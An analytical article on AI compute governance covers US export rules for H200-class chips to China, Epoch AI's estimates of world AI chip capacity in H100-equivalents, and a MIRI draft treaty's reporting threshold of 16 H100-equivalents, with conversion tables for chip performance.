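The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS's default was to refuse licences for restricted chips bound for China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argues in a press release that controlled sales of the H200 will strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

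The bandwidth figure covers all of a chip's working memory, whether or not it sits in the same package, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by moving memory elsewhere on the circuit board. A chip has to be under both ceilings to qualify. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both of the rule's limits, so NVIDIA needed to reduce only one figure to produce the H800.

The new rule still does not do what IFP proposed. Memory bandwidth now helps determine which restricted chips BIS may license, but the rule does not restrict chips with fast memory and a low TPP. A new chip similar to the H20 could still fall outside the general limits.

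Memory bandwidth, the second measure, can distinguish chips that have the same TPP. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on chips within two narrow ranges, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The first range, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, includes the H200. The H100 does arithmetic at the same speed and so has the same TPP, but the tariff does not apply to it because its memory bandwidth is only 3,350 gigabytes per second.

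The rule also caps quantity. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product that US customers have received for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application. BIS describes the cap more loosely in its introduction to the rule, in terms of shipments. For a single product, capping total TPP is equivalent to capping the number of chips, because every unit has the same TPP. The two could differ only if BIS let a company combine different products in one calculation.

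CNAS estimates that the cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming two million sold worldwide and 85% of those sold to US customers. The 85% is the least certain part of the estimate because it comes from Epoch AI's early-2025 data on AI clusters, which covered only a small part of the world's capacity. If the estimate is right, the cap for this one product is about 13.5 billion TPP, or 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical country over three years. Adding AMD's chip brings CNAS's total to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, more than twice its estimate of China's own production in 2026. Approving every type of chip that the rule newly makes eligible, including the H100, would raise the total to 2.3 million.

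CNAS expects the result to grow little because it depends on US purchases of a product that American buyers have largely stopped ordering. The result does not depend on China's existing computing capacity, which Moolenaar's 10% limit was meant to take into account.

Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory confirm each product's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size, though the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. This is stricter than the 2023 definition, which relies on the manufacturer's claims. Exporters must certify that their sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that could serve American customers. CNAS doubts that anyone can honestly certify this while the factories are oversubscribed. It also considers the limits on military use nearly unenforceable once the chips are in China, and notes that the administration can change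 the rule or exceed its own cap at any time.

It was unclear in January whether China wanted the chips. Mayer Brown and CNAS both cite reports that Chinese customs officials were holding up H200s and that the government had told companies to buy them only when necessary. US lawmakers had introduced a bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice of such licences, and the House had passed another that would extend export controls to cloud services.

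Quartz reported that the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that companies headquartered in China, and their subsidiaries, need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located (Tolomia, 2026). BIS described this as a clarification of requirements in force since 2023. The guidance did not change the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.

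## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents

A cap on China's share of the world's computing capacity, such as the one Moolenaar proposed, would require knowing how much capacity exists. Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so anyone who wants a total has to estimate it. Epoch AI released a large set of such estimates in January 2026, expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e).

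### The 8-bit convention

One H100e is the H100's peak dense rate with 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI divides another chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by this figure to get the chip's weight. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of estimates, gives Google's TPU v7 a weight of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The 8-bit numbers can be integers or floating-point, but 4-bit rates don't count. For a chip without a faster 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the chip's best rate in a wider format.

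Epoch AI uses a reference chip because a number of H100s is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second. It chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It compares chips by their speed at 8-bit operations because it understands that major developers now use 8 bits for both training and inference. It acknowledges that using a different bit width, or Total Processing Performance, would change some of the ratios between chips, but it thinks the choice seldom matters because halving the width usually doubles the speed.

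These weights follow from the quarterly sales figures that Epoch AI publishes:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| H100, H200, H800 | NVIDIA | 1.00 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| A100 | NVIDIA | 0.32 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| H20 | NVIDIA | 0.15 |

The H100, H200 and H800 each count as exactly one H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and the H800 has slower links to other chips.

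### From revenue to numbers of chips

Epoch AI's method for counting chips depends on what each company discloses. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) start their NVIDIA estimate from the company's quarterly reports of revenue from AI computing products. This revenue totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. They split it among chip models using NVIDIA's statements to investors, such as one that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in one quarter of 2025. They then divide each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold.

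Chip prices are uncertain. Press reports and analysts have put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and it is often unclear whether that price includes part of the server. Epoch AI therefore gives each price a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the uncertainty interval.

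Figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on Epoch AI's count. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips. At $25,000 each, that would be five million chips, but Epoch AI assumes a higher average price and estimates 4.3 million. Its estimate is close to Huang's figure partly because it raised its price assumptions after the correction of a coding error pushed its count above his.

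Blackwell is a better test of Epoch AI's model, which gives 2.54 million chips by the same date, about 15% below the three million that Huang's disclosure implies. His slide said six million because he counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a GPU. An authority that asked companies only for their number of GPUs could therefore get answers that differ by a factor of two for the same hardware, while the total in H100e would be the same under either count.

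Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI semiconductors but not the number of chips. About 65–70% of that revenue comes from custom processors. Subtracting what Meta, the other main customer, spent in 2024 leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing Broadcom a gross margin of 50–65%. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500.

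Epoch AI must also estimate which TPUs Google bought, which can affect the capacity estimate more than the number of chips does. In January 2026, it revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly production moves from one generation to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated total capacity rose by 36%. A v6e costs Google about one and a half times as much as a v5e but counts for nearly five times as many H100e, so attributing more of the spending to the v6e raises the capacity estimate substantially.

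AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split. Epoch AI is least sure of its estimate for Amazon, which starts from two data centres with a total of 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that they hold about half of all Trainium2 chips deployed.

### The Ascend 910B and 910C

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and relies on other analysts' counts, which differ widely for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected many more of the newer 910C than of the 910B, while the broker Bernstein expected equal numbers. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascends of all types, though it may have left out chips that contained imported parts. Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis's figures because that firm's work is much more detailed.

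| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e at Epoch AI's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 558,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 394,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 71,000–154,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The chips' published speeds also conflict. The usual figure for the 910B is 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but its variants range from 280 to 400. The 910C is listed at either 780 or 800. The 910B is twice as fast at 8 bits, or 560 to 800 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumes that this chip's speed also roughly doubles, to between 1,500 and 1,600.

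Their simulation draws from these ranges and from ranges for the number of chips. It gives about 70,000 H100e for the 910B and 460,000 for the 910C. The total is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of chips. If Huawei shipped exactly 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, the total would be 511,000 H100e at the lowest published and assumed speeds and 566,000 at the highest, a difference of 55,000. Using Bernstein's count instead of SemiAnalysis's changes the total by three times that amount. Bernstein's count falls below Epoch AI's interval, which mostly allows for error in the preferred source's count and not for the possibility that another source is right. A note in the sales data describes the intervals for Ascend numbers as "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally.

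The estimate assumes that the 910C runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the simulation does not include the risk that this is wrong. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits, the total for 2025 would drop to about 310,000 H100e. That seems unlikely, since the 910B does double its speed, but the error would be larger than any covered by the published speed ranges.

For chips with a settled specification, the conversion adds no uncertainty at all. Epoch AI's intervals for shipments in the third quarter of 2024 show the difference:

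| Chip | Number shipped, 90% interval | H100e, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 676,000–930,000 | 676,000–930,000 |
| TPU v5e | 216,000–535,000 | 42,900–106,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 87,500–125,000 | 27,400–46,000 |

The upper end of the range for the TPU is about 2.5 times the lower end in both columns. For the 910B, this ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.7 because both the number of chips and their speed are uncertain.

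Epoch AI combines the H100 and H200 in the H100 row because NVIDIA does not report them separately. This does not affect the H100e total, but an estimate of total memory would need separate counts, since an H200 has about three-quarters more memory than an H100.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which accompanied the first release on 8 January 2026, put the combined capacity of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100e. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, and data centres typically need about twice as much power as their chips.

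The total covers chips delivered since 2022 by five designers: NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It includes chips waiting to be installed and chips that have since been retired, though Epoch AI argues that retirements make little difference while sales are growing so fast. It excludes chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer.

Reported growth rates differ partly because some describe all existing chips and others only new ones. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

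The total grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, 15 million H100e at the start of 2026 would become about 39 million a year later.

Chip counts alone would understate this growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The capacity shipped doubled to two million H100e because Google was buying more powerful TPUs.

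Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 come to about 710,000 H100e, less than 5% of the world total at the start of 2026. Even a large error in that figure would hardly change the world total. It would change China's total much more, because those chips make up over a third of the Chinese capacity that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the end of 2025.

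### Capacity for running AI agents

Epoch AI cautions that conversions into H100e are approximate and work best for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. Running AI agents makes different demands on a chip. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. Each step adds to the text the model must take into account, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

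Reprocessing all that text at every step would be wasteful, so the system caches its intermediate results, usually in accelerator memory. Every agent needs its own cache, which the chip must read to produce each new token. The number of agents a chip can serve therefore depends heavily on how much memory is left after the model is loaded.

Suppose a chip's share of a model takes up 60 gigabytes and each agent's cache takes 10. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for two agents, while an H200 with 141 has room for eight. Both chips count as one H100e. (In practice operators spread large models over many chips, and the speed of the links between them becomes important too.)

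Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to take these factors into account. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when running agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision formats.

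By this index, an NVIDIA GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200, though its peak 8-bit capacity is only about 2.5 times as high. Differences like this explain why capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2 to 5.1, so uncertainty about shipments and the mix of chips can't account for the gap. By the end of that period, NVIDIA's Blackwell family made up half of the world's peak 8-bit capacity but about 73% of its capacity for running agents.

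The index is calculated rather than measured, and it doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. The comparison between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but if the H200 performed as calculated, the GB300's lead over it would shrink from eightfold to fourfold.

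SemiAnalysis also measured large differences between chips, but the size of the difference depends on the test. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* uses recorded sessions of coding agents. When each user received 107 tokens per second, a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips produced 11,814 tokens per second and an H200 produced 70, a ratio of 169. Memory probably explains much of the gap, because Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128.

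In another test, SemiAnalysis ran a one-trillion-parameter model on much shorter texts. At 40 tokens per second per user, the B300, which is closely related to the GB300, was only 2.5 times as fast as the H200. That is close to its advantage in peak 8-bit operations, so H100e would have predicted this result quite well, though it would have predicted the Kimi K3 result very badly.

Epoch AI's index does not show how chips compare for every agent either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's design. An index based on contexts of 20,000 tokens could rank the same chips differently.

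Agent capacity may not keep growing so much faster than 8-bit capacity. Much of the difference came from the one-time switch from Hopper to Blackwell, and Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2-fold per chip, instead of eightfold, from the next step, from the GB300 to a Rubin chip. A regulator using H100e to limit how many agents a company could run would still have missed a large part of the past year's growth.

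### Using the unit in a rule

Epoch AI's estimates are useful even with considerable error. Most of its intervals run from about the median divided by 1.5 to about 1.5 times the median. That is accurate enough to show whether world capacity is doubling every nine months or every two years, especially since some errors cancel out in a total. Epoch AI can also revise its figures, as it did when it raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36%, and it can publish a second index if the first proves too narrow.

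A regulator has to decide whether each holder is over the reporting threshold, and the holder needs to know this beforehand. A 36% revision could turn a holder who had correctly filed nothing into an offender. Leaving out small manufacturers barely affects a world total, but it would give buyers an obvious way to avoid reporting. Companies have no reason to redesign a chip to improve its place in Epoch AI's statistics, whereas NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit just under the US export limits.

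The main source of uncertainty also differs. Epoch AI mostly doesn't know how many chips there are, and converting them to H100e usually adds little uncertainty. A holder can count its own chips exactly, so its main uncertainty is the conversion. For Huawei's 910B, using the highest published speed instead of the lowest changes the 2025 estimate by about 24,000 H100e, or less than 0.2% of the world total at the start of 2026. But a holder with 45 of these chips has 12.7 H100e at the lowest published speed and 18.2 at the highest. If the reporting threshold is 16 H100e, that holder can't tell whether to report unless the rule specifies which published speed to use or requires a laboratory to measure the chip's speed.

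## The draft treaty that sets the line at 16 H100-equivalents

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that no government has adopted. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They published the draft in November 2025 and have since revised it. They write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and that its numbers are best guesses that need further study.

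The treaty would limit training runs directly. Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 operations would have to report it and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for post-training (further training of an existing model). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit another run of that size. The draft adds a hardware threshold to help enforce these limits.

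### The two definitions

Article II defines one H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100 (SXM version), which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824 under US export controls. Sixteen H100s can perform 1.58 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, roughly a thirteenth of the smallest shipment that sellers would have had to report in advance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

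A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their separate chassis add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Any one of these is enough, whereas the 2023 executive order required both a shared site and a link four times as fast. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so people won't form a cluster merely by being online. (The definition also has a memory limit, which matters mostly when an owner divides hardware into small groups.)

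The draft gives several examples of covered clusters. The right-hand column converts them at the chips' 16-bit rates.

| Example | H100-equivalents, approximately |
|---|---|
| Three servers with eight H100s each in one building | 24 |
| A pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 |
| NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips | 180 |
| Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips | 300 |

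Two servers with eight H100s each fall outside the definition, because a covered cluster must have more than 16 H100-equivalents. With newer chips, one full server exceeds that limit. A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so seven are enough to exceed it.

The draft's examples also include every supercomputer, even though many do no AI work. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the draft covers any hardware above the line that its owner could configure to train or run AI. A weather service might have to declare a computer that has never trained a model. Inspectors could treat that site differently from a former AI training centre, but they would still have to confirm how the computer was being used.

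Crossing the line has larger consequences than under the American rules. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. Countries must update the register at least every 90 days, and must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips count as working until that body certifies their destruction. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

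### Why operations per second, and why the H100

Scher and colleagues measure clusters by operations per second because they consider speed the most important property of hardware for training AI, though others, such as the amount of fast memory, also matter. They express the speed in H100s because the chip is a familiar point of comparison.

The first reason is sound for a treaty about training but would be less sound for one about inference, where memory matters more. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by being run. It acknowledges that governments would also have to control inference if a model could automate much of AI development.

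### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose the threshold as a compromise. They want it high enough to spare ordinary people. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. The threshold must also be low enough that a prohibited training run on undeclared chips would take impractically long, and that a developer would struggle to spread the work over many small clusters.

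Scher and colleagues knew that a threshold of 16 would be hard to enforce, but they chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder. They think that authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

The draft treaty's timetable allows for the difficulty of finding clusters. Authorities would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years to find all the rest. Owners would have to declare their hardware much sooner, so the two years matter only for those who hide it. But a hidden cluster of 90 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 130 days, so enforcing the line for clusters of that size would depend heavily on owners' honesty during the treaty's first two years.

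The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries an earlier version of the draft, whose *Article V Chip Consolidation* sets the same line for the same reasons. The book itself suggested a limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and the draft mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision. The head of the technical body could lower the line immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

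### How long a prohibited run would take

At 50% utilisation and 16 bits, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.5 operations per second, or about 7.9 × 10^15. At that rate, 10^22 operations take 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days. The other times scale in proportion, and all the times halve at the H100's 8-bit rate.

| Total operations | Rule above this total | 16 H100s at 16 bits | 16 H100s at 8 bits |
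|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Report and approval | 15 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | No post-training | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training at all | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues base their case on the 8-bit times, and describe the assumptions of 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation as realistic but optimistic. They accept that people could reach 10^22 operations on undeclared chips. They consider 10^24 "somewhat impractical", which seems fair, since a developer would have to run two servers continuously for two years to train a model with a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

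The times halve at 8 bits because the draft counts either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation counts as two, but an 8-bit operation counts as one rather than a half. A developer therefore can't reduce the declared total by switching to narrower numbers.

The hardware definition treats narrow formats differently, because TPP gives them less weight. This could weaken the line. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers on chips that are four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, a cluster with the same TPP as 16 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in one year instead of two, and would still not have to register.

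The line also offers much less protection against prohibited post-training. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 73 days, which is feasible for a small company. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 240 billion tokens. Many strong models are free to download, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using them, so undeclared hardware would be most useful for post-training. Yet they justify the line only by how long 10^22 and 10^24 operations would take. To make a prohibited post-training run take two years as well, they would have to lower the line to 1.6 H100-equivalents.

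All these times assume that the same number of operations always produces the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 operations today with only 1.1 × 10^23, which 16 H100s complete in 81 days. To offset this, the line would have to fall at the same pace and would be below a single H100 after three years. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, and Scher and colleagues call the hardware line "plausibly sufficient" only in combination with that restriction.

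### Sixteen H100s and the order's 10^20

The executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 6,300 times the treaty's line if both refer to 16-bit operations, and about 3,200 times if the order refers to 8-bit operations. A cluster at the order's threshold could perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's absolute limit, in under six hours at 50% utilisation.

The two are also similar in how long a cluster at the hardware threshold takes to complete a reportable training run: about 23 days for the order, and 15 days for the treaty with 16 H100s at 16-bit precision. The treaty's threshold is so much lower because the treaty covers training runs ten thousand times smaller.

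### Is the line needlessly low?

One reader of the proposal thought the line could be set higher. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 operations and had not caused a catastrophe. By the reader's calculation, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform that many operations at 16-bit precision. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years to match the largest models. The reader added that such models would not fit into the memory of so few chips.

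The drafters replied that the treaty's ceiling is 10^24 operations, not 5 × 10^26, and that the calculation should use the H100's 8-bit rate. Together, these corrections shorten the calculated time by a factor of 1,000. At 8 bits, 64 H100s reach the treaty's ceiling in six months, so setting the line at 64 would do little to support the ban.

This answers the calculation, but it moves the disagreement to the ceiling on training compute. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the largest existing models because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also expect a run of 10^24 operations to produce a more capable model by the time a treaty could take effect than it does now. Someone content to freeze AI at its present frontier could accept a higher ceiling. If the aim is for prohibited runs to take two years on undeclared hardware, a ceiling of 5 × 10^26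 operations would allow a line of 8,000 H100s, ignoring algorithmic progress.

However, at a threefold gain each year, that progress would use up the reader's tenfold allowance in a little over two years. The allowance could last 50 years only if the ban on research worked very well, and a regulator who doubted this would want a wide margin.

### The cost to universities and small firms

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. So the line exempts hobbyists, but some academic AI labs would fall above it and others below. A lab just above it would have to give up physical control of its chips. With 24 H100s, it could also exceed 10^22 operations in about five days at 8-bit precision. Inspectors from two governments would have to approve any run that large, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

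The draft's example of three servers in one building does not specify who owns them. The treaty might therefore count two departments that share a machine room as one cluster, which could put them over the threshold even if neither has more than 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues do not think relocation would be too burdensome, because owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy the chips or subsidise the electricity at the new site. That is a reasonable answer for a lab that mainly needs computing time, but it is less convincing for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data off its premises, or for engineers who experiment with the hardware itself.

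The number of affected organisations could be large even if they own little of the world's capacity. If 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in existence at the start of 2026 were in clusters of 24, there would be 6,250 such clusters. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would leave fewer sites to inspect, but officials would first have to deal with each owner.

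A staged approach could postpone some of this burden. Scher and colleagues consider starting with clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and gradually lowering the threshold. They worry that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips, though a state intent on cheating would probably not rely on university clusters.

### Gaming cards

Gamers own powerful chips too, because gaming graphics cards are also good at the arithmetic AI uses. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) equates 100 gaming cards with 33 H100s, which is near the lower end of that range. At that rate, about 48 cards would reach the treaty's line. It would take 160 cards if each had a tenth of an H100's capacity.

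Hardly any household has 48 gaming cards, so the comparison supports the claim that individuals fall below the line, but some small businesses may not. The definition covers chips in the same place that someone could configure for AI, so an internet café or an animation studio with 50 fast PCs would apparently have a covered cluster. Gaming cards have much less memory than an H100, so such a cluster would be less useful for training large models than its speed suggests. The draft leaves many technical details to later annexes and to the technical body, which could exempt such hardware.

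Readers objected that an earlier text made the H100 look more exotic than it is by comparing it with the ordinary processors in consumer computers instead of with gaming cards. One of the drafters conceded that the H100 is probably less than ten times as fast as the best consumer cards, and expected the treaty to control the desktop cards that NVIDIA markets for AI. The drafter defended the comparison by arguing that losing top-end cards would be tolerable, while having to ban ordinary laptops would make the treaty extremely burdensome or impossible.

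A determined buyer could also assemble a covered cluster from gaming cards bought one at a time. The draft asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and each of these purchases would fall below that level.

### A falling price

The claim that few individuals own 16 H100s depends partly on their price, and computing power tends to get cheaper. If the price of a given capacity halves every two years, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $125,000 in 2029 and $31,000 in 2033, which is what a single H100 cost in 2025. By then the line would cover many small firms and some hobbyists. The coalition could raise the line to exempt them, but larger clusters could then go undeclared, and they would need less time to complete a prohibited run.

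The treaty would slow the fall in prices by restricting research into more efficient AI chips and allowing the United States and China to cap annual chip production. But a ban on large training runs would leave companies with many chips they no longer needed, and if they sold them, used H100s could become cheap quite quickly. The revision that Scher and colleagues have in mind would make the problem worse. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and at the same assumed rate, equivalent capacity would cost about $62,000 in 2029.

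## Converting chips with different number formats into H100-equivalents

The draft treaty describes an H100-equivalent (H100e) both by its 16-bit speed and by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. An H100 counts as one H100e under all three measures. A chip from NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, counts as 4.0 H100e by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by TPP or 8-bit speed. Three Rubin chips would therefore stay below the treaty's threshold of 16 H100e if measured by 16-bit speed, but two would exceed it if measured by TPP.

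### Four conversion rules

A chip's weight is the number of H100s it counts as. Each of the following rules divides a figure for the chip by the same figure for an H100, with speeds in trillions of operations per second:

- 16-bit rule: weight = dense 16-bit rate ÷ 989
- 8-bit rule: weight = dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979
- TPP rule: weight = highest value of (dense rate × bit length) ÷ 15,832
- Headline rule: weight = highest advertised rate ÷ 3,958

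The TPP rule uses the H100's 8-bit product, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The treaty's figure of 15,824 makes no practical difference.

The headline rule applies in practice if a law refers only to "peak performance" and holders report the highest advertised speed. That speed is the sparse 8-bit rate for an H100 but usually the sparse 4-bit rate for newer chips, so the rule compares speeds at different kinds of arithmetic.

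### The weights of thirteen chips

NVIDIA lists most speeds of its B200 and B300 chips as sparse totals for a server with eight chips. Dividing by eight gives the speed per chip, and dividing by two converts the sparse rate to the dense rate. The B200 server's 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore come to 72,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 2 = 4,500 trillion per chip. A holder who forgot both divisions would declare sixteen times the correct figure.

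The A100's rates come from an NVIDIA data sheet (2021), and Rubin's come from a preliminary one issued in June 2026. For the MI series, the table uses a data sheet, a conference presentation and a brochure from AMD. The Ascend 910C's speeds come from You and colleagues, who assumed the 8-bit rate. For the TPUs and Trainium2, the table repeats Epoch AI's weights, which follow the 8-bit rule only. A dash marks a missing figure.

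| Chip | Dense rate at 16 / 8 / 4 bits, trillion per second | 16-bit rule | 8-bit rule | TPP rule | Headline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 / 624 / 1,248 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 / 1,979 / – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 / 1,979 / – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 / 4,500 / 9,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 / 4,500 / 13,500 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
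| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 / 17,500 / 35,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 / 383 / – | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 / 2,615 / – | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AMD MI350X | 2,307 / 4,614 / 9,227 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 / 1,500–1,600 (assumed) / – | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 0.93 | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | – | – | 2.3 | – | – |
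| Amazon Trainium2 | – | – | 0.67 | – | – |

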